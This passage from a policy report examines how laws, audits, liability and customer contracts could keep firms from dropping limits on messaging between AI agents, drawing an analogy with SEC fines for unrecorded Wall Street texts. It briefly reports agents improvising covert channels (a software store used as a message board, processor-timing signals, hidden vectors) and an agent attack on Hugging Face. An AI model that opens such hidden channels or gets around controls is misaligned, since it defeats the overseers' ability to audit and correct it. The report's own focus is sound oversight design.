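The embedded evaluators could make hidden changes easier to discover. None of OpenAI's four assignments is mainly about communication between agents, but METR's search for misaligned behaviour in a training run could turn up forbidden messages. The work would be difficult, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons in a multi-agent system than in a single model. Checking which channels are open is easier than predicting how the agents will behave, but the evaluators would need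 access to the settings and logs.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its regular Risk Reports, or to record and report noteworthy changes. The policy also mentions internal compartmentalisation and restrictions on AI models as likely parts of an industry-wide case against sabotage. Anthropic could still drop a communication limit described in a Risk Report, but it would have to disclose the change if it was significant. This would partly remove the secrecy that makes such limits easy to abandon.

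### Antitrust law and agreements among rivals

The firms in the two-firm game could agree to keep the limit, but in the United States such an agreement could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

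Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a court could readily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and the firms may have to pay only actual damages instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

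An agreement on communication limits is probably easier to defend legally. Each firm could still sell as many agents as it wanted and release new models at any time, so the agreement would look more like a technical standard than a cut in output. Felstead lists shared standards among the ways AI companies could cooperate on safety. The firms would still face some risk if the limit made their agents slower or less capable, because customers could complain that the firms had agreed not to compete on quality. A narrow limit backed by evidence that it prevents accidents would be legally safer than a broad ban that mainly protects firms from a faster rival.

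The uncertainty can discourage firms even if they would win in court. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators. He proposes new guidelines, an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, and an amendment that would allow temporary, reviewable restrictions on output when they reduce a demonstrated risk.

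Firms that want an answer sooner can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review", in which the department explains how it would apply the law. A firm that adopts a communication limit on its own does not need a review, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

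## Laws, audits and customer demands that could hold a limit in place

A law could use fines or compulsory audits to stop a firm from quietly dropping a communication limit. But none of the main rules of 2026 specifies which of a firm's agents may message each other. Most require large AI developers to publish and follow a safety plan, so they make a limit binding only if the developer has included it in the plan.

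### Illinois and its yearly audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strictest checks of the state laws. It covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

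Under the Act, the framework must explain how the developer handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Act doesn't mention multi-agent systems, but a developer could describe its limits on agent communication in the framework and would then have to keep to them.

From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. In the two-firm game, where a firm gained $3 million a year by dropping the limit while the other kept it, a $1 million fine would be too small to deter that firm even if it were certain to be caught.

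Developers in Illinois must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The attack would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A similar accident could therefore go unreported.

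### New York, California, the EU and the White House

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Illinois law but doesn't require audits. The final version requires safety plans and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but legislators removed the third-party audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

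California has required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since it passed SB 53 in 2025. Its two new laws of September 2026 concern the people who do the checking:

- **SB 813** tells a state agency to start selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI systems, by 2028. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary.
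- **AB 1405** creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which nobody outside the register may sell the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its independence rules, such as a ban on seeking a job with the audited company during the audit.

Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, but both could make audits more reliable where another law or a customer demands one.

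The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the few providers of the most advanced ones. These providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a provider that follows the code meets the Act's requirements, which is a strong incentive to sign. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies to models, not to the systems that customers build with them, but it also states that risk assessment should take account of the system architecture, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. A provider that expects customers to run its model in teams would therefore have reason to assess how those teams communicate.

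The EU can also impose heavier sanctions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

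On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty | Link to agent communication |
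|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly auditor, Attorney General | Up to $1m, then $3m | The developer's own plan |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Attorney General | Up to $1m, then $3m | The developer's own plan |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Attorney General | Civil penalty | The developer's own plan |
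| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that seek designation | State agency | None for developers | Possible methods for assessing agents |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State agency | Removal from the register | Auditors' independence |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m | System architecture in the risk assessment |
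| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | External auditor | None | General internal controls |

These instruments barely cover the many firms that only run agents. A bank that uses a vendor's coding agents doesn't train a frontier model, so the developer laws don't stop it from turning on messaging between those agents.

### A developer can rewrite its plan

A framework that the developer writes itself is a weak guarantee that a limit will last. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could remove a communication limit, let its agents message each other and explain the decision a few weeks later. The auditor would then check the developer against the new framework. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in much the same way, by publishing a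 new policy with its reasons.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to US securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. Disclosure puts some pressure on developers, because customers and journalists can ask why a developer removed a limit. The Act also penalises materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises a limit that it has secretly dropped.

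The same rules give developers a reason to make only vague promises. An auditor can test the promise that "workers exchange messages only with their coordinator", while a promise to "apply appropriate controls to agent communication" is nearly impossible to break. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, even to a company that intends to keep the limit.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring notice before a change instead of after it, or by letting an outside body judge whether the plan is good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing of frontier models and for the power to block or reverse a release (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The committee was considering an earlier version of the bill, under which a state commission would have written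 standards for judging whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would require large developers to hire government-licensed verification organisations. An evaluator with such a mandate could object to a missing communication limit even if the developer had never promised one.

### What an auditor would have to check

The Illinois Act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although developers may require them to read it on site and restrict their notes. It doesn't explain how to audit a communication limit. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, developed for organisations that use agents, is a useful starting point. It treats the links between agents, and the protocols they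 use to communicate, as possible sources of risk. It also covers each agent's access rights and the monitoring that lets people reconstruct what happened. Together with the failures in the earlier cases, this suggests five checks:

1. **The declared topology.** The auditor gets a list of which agents may message each other on each type of task and compares it with the live settings. Without such a list, the auditor can't say which messages break the rule.
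2. **Shared state.** The auditor lists every file, memory, task list and service that at least two agents can reach, and notes who can read and who can write. The list has to include services meant for something else, since OpenAI's agents used a software store as their message board.
3. **Message logs.** Every sender and receiver in the logs should be a permitted pair. The messages also have to be readable, which rules out hidden vectors unless the auditor has a reliable way to interpret them.
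4. **Unintended channels.** The auditor tries to get information from one agent to another that should be isolated from it. The inventory of shared state shows where to start, but the test should also cover routes that nobody listed.
5. **Changes since the last audit.** The auditor goes through every new setting, software version and exception, with its date, its reason and the person who approved it.

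Logs are useful only if nobody can alter them without detection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records of every stage of an agent's work. Each entry can, for example, include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that deleting an entry breaks the sequence. But such a log can't reveal a message that the software never recorded, so the channel test is also necessary.

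### Auditing a hub-only coding team

Suppose a developer's plan promises that five coding workers exchange messages only with their coordinator. The six agents form 15 possible pairs. The plan lets five of those pairs exchange messages, so the auditor has to confirm that the other ten cannot.

The inventory lists three kinds of shared state: the code, a software store and a saved memory. The workers need the code, so the plan should name it as an exception. They don't need a common memory, and the auditor recommends separate ones. The logs show that the workers sent 10,040 messages to the coordinator, which received 10,000. The missing 40 may be failed deliveries, but the auditor needs to confirm this.

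For the channel test, the auditor uses a copy of the system. One worker gets a random six-digit number, and another gets a task that it can't finish without the number. The chance of guessing the number is one in a million, so a correct answer almost certainly means the number got through. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that no channel exists, because the agents may not have tried to communicate. OpenAI's agents started looking for help when given unsolvable tasks, so a test with only easy tasks could miss a channel that agents would find on harder ones.

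Even a careful yearly audit can miss a changed setting. Suppose an auditor visits on 15 January in 2028 and 2029, and an engineer allows direct messages between worker agents from 1 March to 1 December 2028 to speed up a difficult project. The limit is off for nine months, but the settings look right on both visits. If the firm keeps message logs for only 30 days, the logs from those months will also be gone by the second visit. The Illinois Act sets retention periods for audit reports and for material that a developer redacts, but none for agents' messages.

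Keeping the logs for a year would help, though an auditor who reads only a sample can still miss a short change. If the engineer had opened the channel for three weeks, an auditor checking 12 random days from the year would have missed it about half the time. A complete record of changed settings would reveal it at once. Better still, a program could compare the live settings with the declared topology every day and alert the auditor to any difference, at little cost. The auditor could then use the yearly visit to focus on channels that no setting controls.

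Employees may also notice what an auditor misses. The Illinois Act requires large developers to give staff who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report violations and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. An engineer on an ordinary product team may not be in that group, although the state's general whistleblower law may protect them.

### Closing every channel by default

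A firm could avoid much of this drift by keeping every channel closed until someone decides to open it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's ability to reach others should be "off by default". To send data, the agent would need a permission that names the recipient, the type of data and the purpose, and the firm could withdraw that permission.

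In this design, a program called a sidecar runs alongside each agent and intercepts its messages and its requests to outside services. It can let a message through, remove sensitive parts, block it or ask the user. The rules come from a control system that the agents can't reach. Simple rules, such as a ban on messages between two workers, don't depend on a language model's judgement. Decisions that depend on context, such as whether a customer's details belong in a particular message, go to a slower check that may use a model.

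Under this design, if a software update gave the coding team's workers a messaging tool, they couldn't use it until someone granted them permission. A firm could no longer lose the limit by accident, as Claude Code customers could, and the auditor could start from the list of permissions. But the firm could still grant every permission its engineers asked for. The sidecar also controls only traffic that passes through it, so it wouldn't stop agents from signalling through the timing of a shared processor, as OpenAI's test agents did. Tran and colleagues offer the design as a reference for further work.

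### Liability for the damage

Court-awarded damages could affect a firm more than the state fines, because they grow with the harm. But Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois Act preserves other legal remedies, so a victim could still sue under ordinary law.

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim has to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its agents cause, even if it was careful. The choice matters because when one firm's agents break into another company's systems, as happened in summer 2026, the victim can see the damage but not the settings, logs and ignored warnings that would prove carelessness. OpenAI published much of this evidence about the Hugging Face attack, but another firm might not.

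In the invented example at the start of this report, the expensive limit costs the firm $1.45 per task, after savings on tokens and on its own accidents, and spares outsiders an expected $2.00 of harm. A court that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents should find the firm negligent for dropping the limit. But the firm will keep the limit only if it expects that dropping it would mean paying at least $1.45 of that $2.00 in damages. If victims can prove negligence for only half of the harm, the firm expects to pay $1.00 and drops the limit. If strict liability raised the share to 80 per cent, the firm would expect to pay $1.60 and keep it.

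Strict liability also has drawbacks. A firm may abandon useful work because it may have to pay for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented. A small firm can go bankrupt before it has paid for a large accident, so the threat of bigger damages may not change its behaviour. A firm that pays for every accident also has a reason to hide those that nobody has traced to it, so strict liability works better alongside a duty to report.

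An early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, though the victim could have tried to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a reason to keep any limit that the certifier required. But certifiers might have competed for clients by requiring very little, and a weak certificate would have protected careless developers. The final law contains no such presumption.

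### Customers who want isolation

Some customers will want limits on communication to protect their own data, whatever they think about AI safety. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. If the agent that reads email can also message an agent with access to the accounts, such an attack can reach the accounts too. Agents can also share too much without any attacker. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical information that is appropriate in a health application but ends up with a restaurant-booking service.

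A large buyer can write requirements into its contract, such as a list of permitted channels, a year of message logs, notice before any setting changes and the right to send its own auditor. Such a contract can bind firms that the developer laws don't cover, and the buyer can leave if the supplier breaches it. A buyer without expertise of its own could also ask for the findings of a California verification organisation.

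Customer demand may keep a limit in place only for the customers who insist on it. Suppose a supplier has 20 customers who each pay $1 million a year. Dropping the limit would make its agents more useful and raise revenue from each remaining customer by 5 per cent, but two customers would leave. The supplier would gain $0.9 million from the other 18 and lose $2 million, so it keeps the limit for everyone. If it can offer versions with and without the limit, it keeps the limit only for those two customers and gains the $0.9 million without losing anyone.

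Buyers may also want a different boundary from the one a safety team would choose. A bank wants its agents separated from those of the supplier's other customers, but may let its own agents talk freely to each other. That arrangement protects the bank's data but does little to stop its agents from jointly harming someone else.

### Whether such rules would age or favour large firms

A law that required a particular topology would probably become outdated. Within seven months, Anthropic added several ways for agents to message each other. The best arrangement in Kim and colleagues' tests depended on the model and the task. In Zhu's experiment, some messages prevented violations. A law that required hub-only teams could therefore force firms to keep an arrangement that had become less safe.

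This objection is much weaker against rules about records and permissions, because a duty to declare channels, log messages and record changes applies equally to a hub, a ring or a team of a thousand agents. The details would still need updating if, for example, agents began to exchange hidden vectors, but an agency can revise technical standards more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

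The cost of compliance is a more serious concern. A $1 million audit would take at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company above the Illinois threshold, but 20 per cent for a firm with sales of $5 million. Illinois avoids this by exempting smaller developers from the audit, though this leaves their agents unchecked. Large companies may also gain because they can afford to send experts to the working groups that advise California on standards, where they may favour rules that suit their own systems.

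Scaling the duties to the risk seems better than choosing between a full audit and none. Khoo and colleagues recommend more scrutiny for systems whose agents can do more and less for low-risk ones. A small firm whose agents only edit a test copy of its code might just keep the logs and settings records that its vendor's software produces. If its agents can make payments or change customers' systems, even a small firm should also test for unintended channels. The Illinois audits begin only in 2028, so evidence on whether duties like these change firms' behaviour has to come from rules that have been enforced for longer, such as those on messages at Wall Street firms.

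## Fines for unrecorded messages at Wall Street firms

US securities firms have had to keep records of their business messages for decades, but regulators only began imposing large fines for missing text messages in December 2021. We can therefore compare what firms did before and after a penalty became likely. Unlike limits on AI agents meant to improve safety, the record-keeping rule governs messages between people, and firms limited messaging to comply with it.

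### A duty to keep records

The rule applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities Exchange Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decide which records they must keep, and the SEC set minimum standards in 1939. Another rule, 17a-4, makes them keep all communications about their "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it, according to *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a review by the law firm Sidley. But the SEC explained in 2001 that, for both paper and electronic messages, content and audience determine whether a firm must keep them.

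Firms must keep these messages for three years. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the industry's leading trade association, points out that the original rules deliberately left out spoken conversations. A broker could therefore discuss an order in an unrecorded phone call, but the firm had to keep a text message that said the same thing.

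A firm can keep messages only if they pass through systems that let it copy them. JPMorgan monitored and stored messages on approved channels and prohibited staff from using any others, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Bring $200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution*. The duty to keep records thus limited how staff could communicate, but not whom they could contact.

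### Why staff used private apps anyway

JPMorgan's staff often broke this policy by discussing business over text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the bank kept none of these messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the practice was firm-wide and nobody hid it within the bank. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the policy, also broke it.

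Clients were one reason staff sent unrecorded messages. SIFMA argues that firms have to use the channels their customers prefer, and may otherwise lose business to financial institutions without such strict rules. Speed was probably another reason, since many of these messages replaced short phone calls. An expert quoted in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to pay $125 million penalty over messaging apps* (2021) said the approved systems had also fallen behind the technology that staff used.

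Managers had little reason to object to unrecorded messages. They gained from quick answers and satisfied clients, while the harm from missing records fell mostly on investors and on regulators looking for evidence of fraud.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, found that JPMorgan's staff had used unapproved channels since at least July 2015, nearly six and a half years before the fine. Regulators already knew that such channels could conceal misconduct. When the SEC announced the settlement, then-chair Gary Gensler cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example.

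The rule may have had so little effect because firms expected to gain more from breaking it than they would lose in fines. Suppose private apps bring a firm an extra $5 million a year and the fine for using them is $125 million. Obeying the rule is then more profitable only if the yearly chance of a fine is above 4 per cent (5 / 125). A firm that had watched its competitors use private apps for six years without a large fine could easily have thought the chance was lower.

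### How the violations came to light

The CFTC discovered JPMorgan's violations by accident while investigating some of the bank's trading, for which it had demanded certain communications (CFTC, 2021). Messages from a third party then showed that JPMorgan's traders had been using texts and WhatsApp, and that the bank should have handed over some of these messages itself. When CFTC staff raised the matter, JPMorgan told them it already knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

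JPMorgan admitted the facts and settled with both regulators on the same day. The SEC opened further investigations and invited other firms to report their own violations. The table shows some of the settlements that followed, with averages calculated from the published totals.

| Date | Regulator | Firms | Penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC | JPMorgan | $125m | $125m |
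| December 2021 | CFTC | JPMorgan | $75m | $75m |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 financial institutions | Over $710m | About $65m |
| Fiscal year 2024 | SEC | Over 70 | Over $600m | About $9m |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63.1m | About $5m |

The average probably fell because the SEC moved from the largest banks to smaller firms. The CFTC (2022) announced the September 2022 settlements, and AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* reports those from January 2025.

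The SEC (2026) reports that it brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties. In November 2024, it had already counted more than 100 firms, which exceeds the number of actions, presumably because some actions covered several firms. The CFTC penalties in the table add $785 million, bringing the total above $3 billion. Sidley's figure of over $1.1 billion is far below the SEC's figure.

The SEC (2024) said that firms, including very large ones, received lower penalties or none if they had reported themselves, fixed the problem or cooperated in other ways. Its summary covers several kinds of violation and doesn't state a standard reduction.

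A discount for self-reporting works only if firms see a real risk of being caught. Suppose a firm faces a fine of $24 million, roughly the SEC's average per action, or $5 million if it reports itself. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the expected fine for staying silent is $0.48 million, so it doesn't report. At 50 per cent, the expected fine is $12 million, so it does. The JPMorgan settlement and the investigations that followed may therefore have led firms the SEC had not yet examined to report violations, by making discovery seem more likely.

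### What firms changed

JPMorgan agreed to hire a compliance consultant to review how it retained messages from personal devices and dealt with staff who broke the rules. Other firms also increased their compliance efforts, which Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* attributes to the fines.

SIFMA surveyed member firms for a second letter to the SEC, *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). Firms used between 3 and more than 50 outside vendors to capture emails, texts, chats and other messages. Broker-dealers, including those that also advise investors, spent between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage. One large firm used 42,320 staff hours a year to retain messages, equivalent to about 20 full-time employees, not counting time for reviewing messages.

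Some firms kept more messages than the rule requires. In the survey, 44 per cent had never permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep. SIFMA blames the vague rule and the fear of fines. A firm unsure whether a message counts as "business as such" risks a penalty if it deletes the message, but pays only for storage if it keeps it.

SIFMA wants lighter rules and calls its surveys small and informal, so these figures are a rough guide at best. One of them is clearly wrong. SIFMA reports that large firms keep 28 million messages on a typical weekday and concludes that they may keep over 1 trillion a year, but 28 million a day over 250 working days is 7 billion.

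There is also much better evidence about what firms bought than about what their staff did. The survey did not measure how many employees still used private apps. The fall in new cases since January 2025 can't be used to estimate this either, because the SEC changed its policy at about the same time.

### The SEC turns against its own campaign

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair under President Trump, said in October 2025 that the agency's handling of these cases was "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025). In April 2026, the SEC described the 95 actions as a misallocation of its resources and said it had identified no direct harm to investors in them.

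The industry had long made the same complaint. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), by the investment fund association ICI, calls the penalties against asset managers "vastly disproportionate". SIFMA says the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to prevent violations. The SEC discounted fines for firms that reported violations, fixed problems or cooperated afterwards, so a firm could spend heavily on prevention and still pay the full fine if some employees ignored its policy.

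Lost messages weaken the objection that no harm was proven, because they could have been the only proof of a fraud. In 2021, the SEC said that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several investigations and that some evidence was permanently lost. The missing evidence supports a penalty but doesn't explain why it should be $125 million instead of $12 million. The best defence of large fines is that violations are unlikely to be detected, as in the game between two firms.

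The rule itself has survived so far. Choe and Patrone (2026) report in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss claims against Arete Wealth Management over unrecorded messages. The judge rejected the argument that the rule was unconstitutionally vague. Some commissioners had criticized the rule, but the judge wrote that "the rules say what they say" and was not persuaded by the criticism.

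The SEC planned to propose changes to the record-keeping rules in October 2026, including clarifying or removing the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). It does not appear to have published the proposal on schedule. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that some people at the SEC may resist further changes because the agency had already modernised Rule 17a-4 in October 2022. Firms also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* that FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of priorities.

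### How agents differ from bankers

Like a banker's WhatsApp chat, a forbidden link between AI agents is convenient and rarely visible to outsiders, and much of the harm it can cause falls on people outside the firm. But the two cases differ in important ways, some of which make firms more likely to keep limits on agents and others less likely.

**Recording messages is easier than giving up a channel.** A bank can let its staff text clients if it pays a vendor to capture the texts. A firm that must stop its worker agents from messaging each other has no similar option, and it loses whatever the messages would have contributed. Staff at Wall Street firms ignored a rule that was a relatively small burden, so a limit that makes agents noticeably less capable would probably be harder to enforce.

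**Agents' messages should be easier to record than employees'.** A bank has to control thousands of employees' personal devices, whereas agents run on computers that the firm or its vendor controls. Their messages can go into a log by default, as they did at Cursor. Storage should also be cheap. If the largest storage bill SIFMA cited came from a firm that kept 7 billion messages a year, that firm paid about half a cent per message. At that price, storing the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July would have cost around $370, although large files would cost more. But a log can miss channels that agents improvise, such as the message board OpenAI's agents used.

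A firm can dismiss a trader who uses a forbidden app, and regulators can pursue traders individually. In February 2021, the CFTC accused a trader of making false or misleading statements about deleting messages from a personal device. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, but the threat of punishment can still influence the engineer who opens a channel and the manager who approves it, if somebody records who made the decision. At JPMorgan, some of the people who should have enforced the rule against forbidden apps were breaking it themselves. A manager with a late software project may be just as tempted to let agents communicate outside their limits.

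**Fewer outsiders have a copy of the messages.** The CFTC caught JPMorgan because someone else had the other side of the conversation. When two agents inside one firm exchange messages, the firm controls both sides, so no client or competitor can give them to a regulator. Outsiders found the agents' posts on the German wiki only because the site was public. Regulators would therefore depend more on audits and employees than they did in the Wall Street cases.

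Agents may also fall outside the record-keeping rule. In its 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the SEC to exclude everything that people put into AI tools and everything the tools produce, arguing that these are not communications between natural persons. In its 2026 letter, it also proposed excluding internal "bot-generated content". If the SEC agreed, the rule would not require a bank to keep messages between its agents, even those about a customer's order. Staff might then avoid the rule by having their agents pass on information they would otherwise have sent themselves. SIFMA points out that firms would still have to supervise their employees and could keep more records than the rule required.

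### What the rule achieved without fines

The differences between bankers and agents affect how easily a firm could obey a rule and how easily others could catch the firm breaking it, but they don't weaken the main lesson from JPMorgan. A federal rule and the bank's own written ban were not enough to keep its staff on approved channels while a large fine was unlikely. The bank knew staff were using other channels and let them continue. More than 100 firms had been charged by late 2024, so the problem went beyond one bank.

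Even in those years, the rule gave JPMorgan a reason to maintain approved channels and store the messages sent through them. Without it, even more business might have moved to private apps. It also gave regulators grounds to act once they decided to enforce it. The evidence comes mainly from firms that regulators charged, so we can't tell from it how many others obeyed from the start. But an AI developer could similarly publish a communication limit, configure its main product to follow it, and ignore the exceptions that its engineers make.

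The SEC has retreated, but firms in SIFMA's survey were still keeping far more messages than they thought necessary more than a year after the settlements of January 2025. They may fear FINRA, the courts or a future SEC with different priorities. They have already bought their recording systems, and SIFMA estimates that even switching to its own narrower rules would cost a firm between $6,250 and over $500,000. Firms might keep logging their agents' messages for the same reasons after the threat of a fine had faded, but they would have less reason to keep a limit that made their agents fail at valuable tasks.
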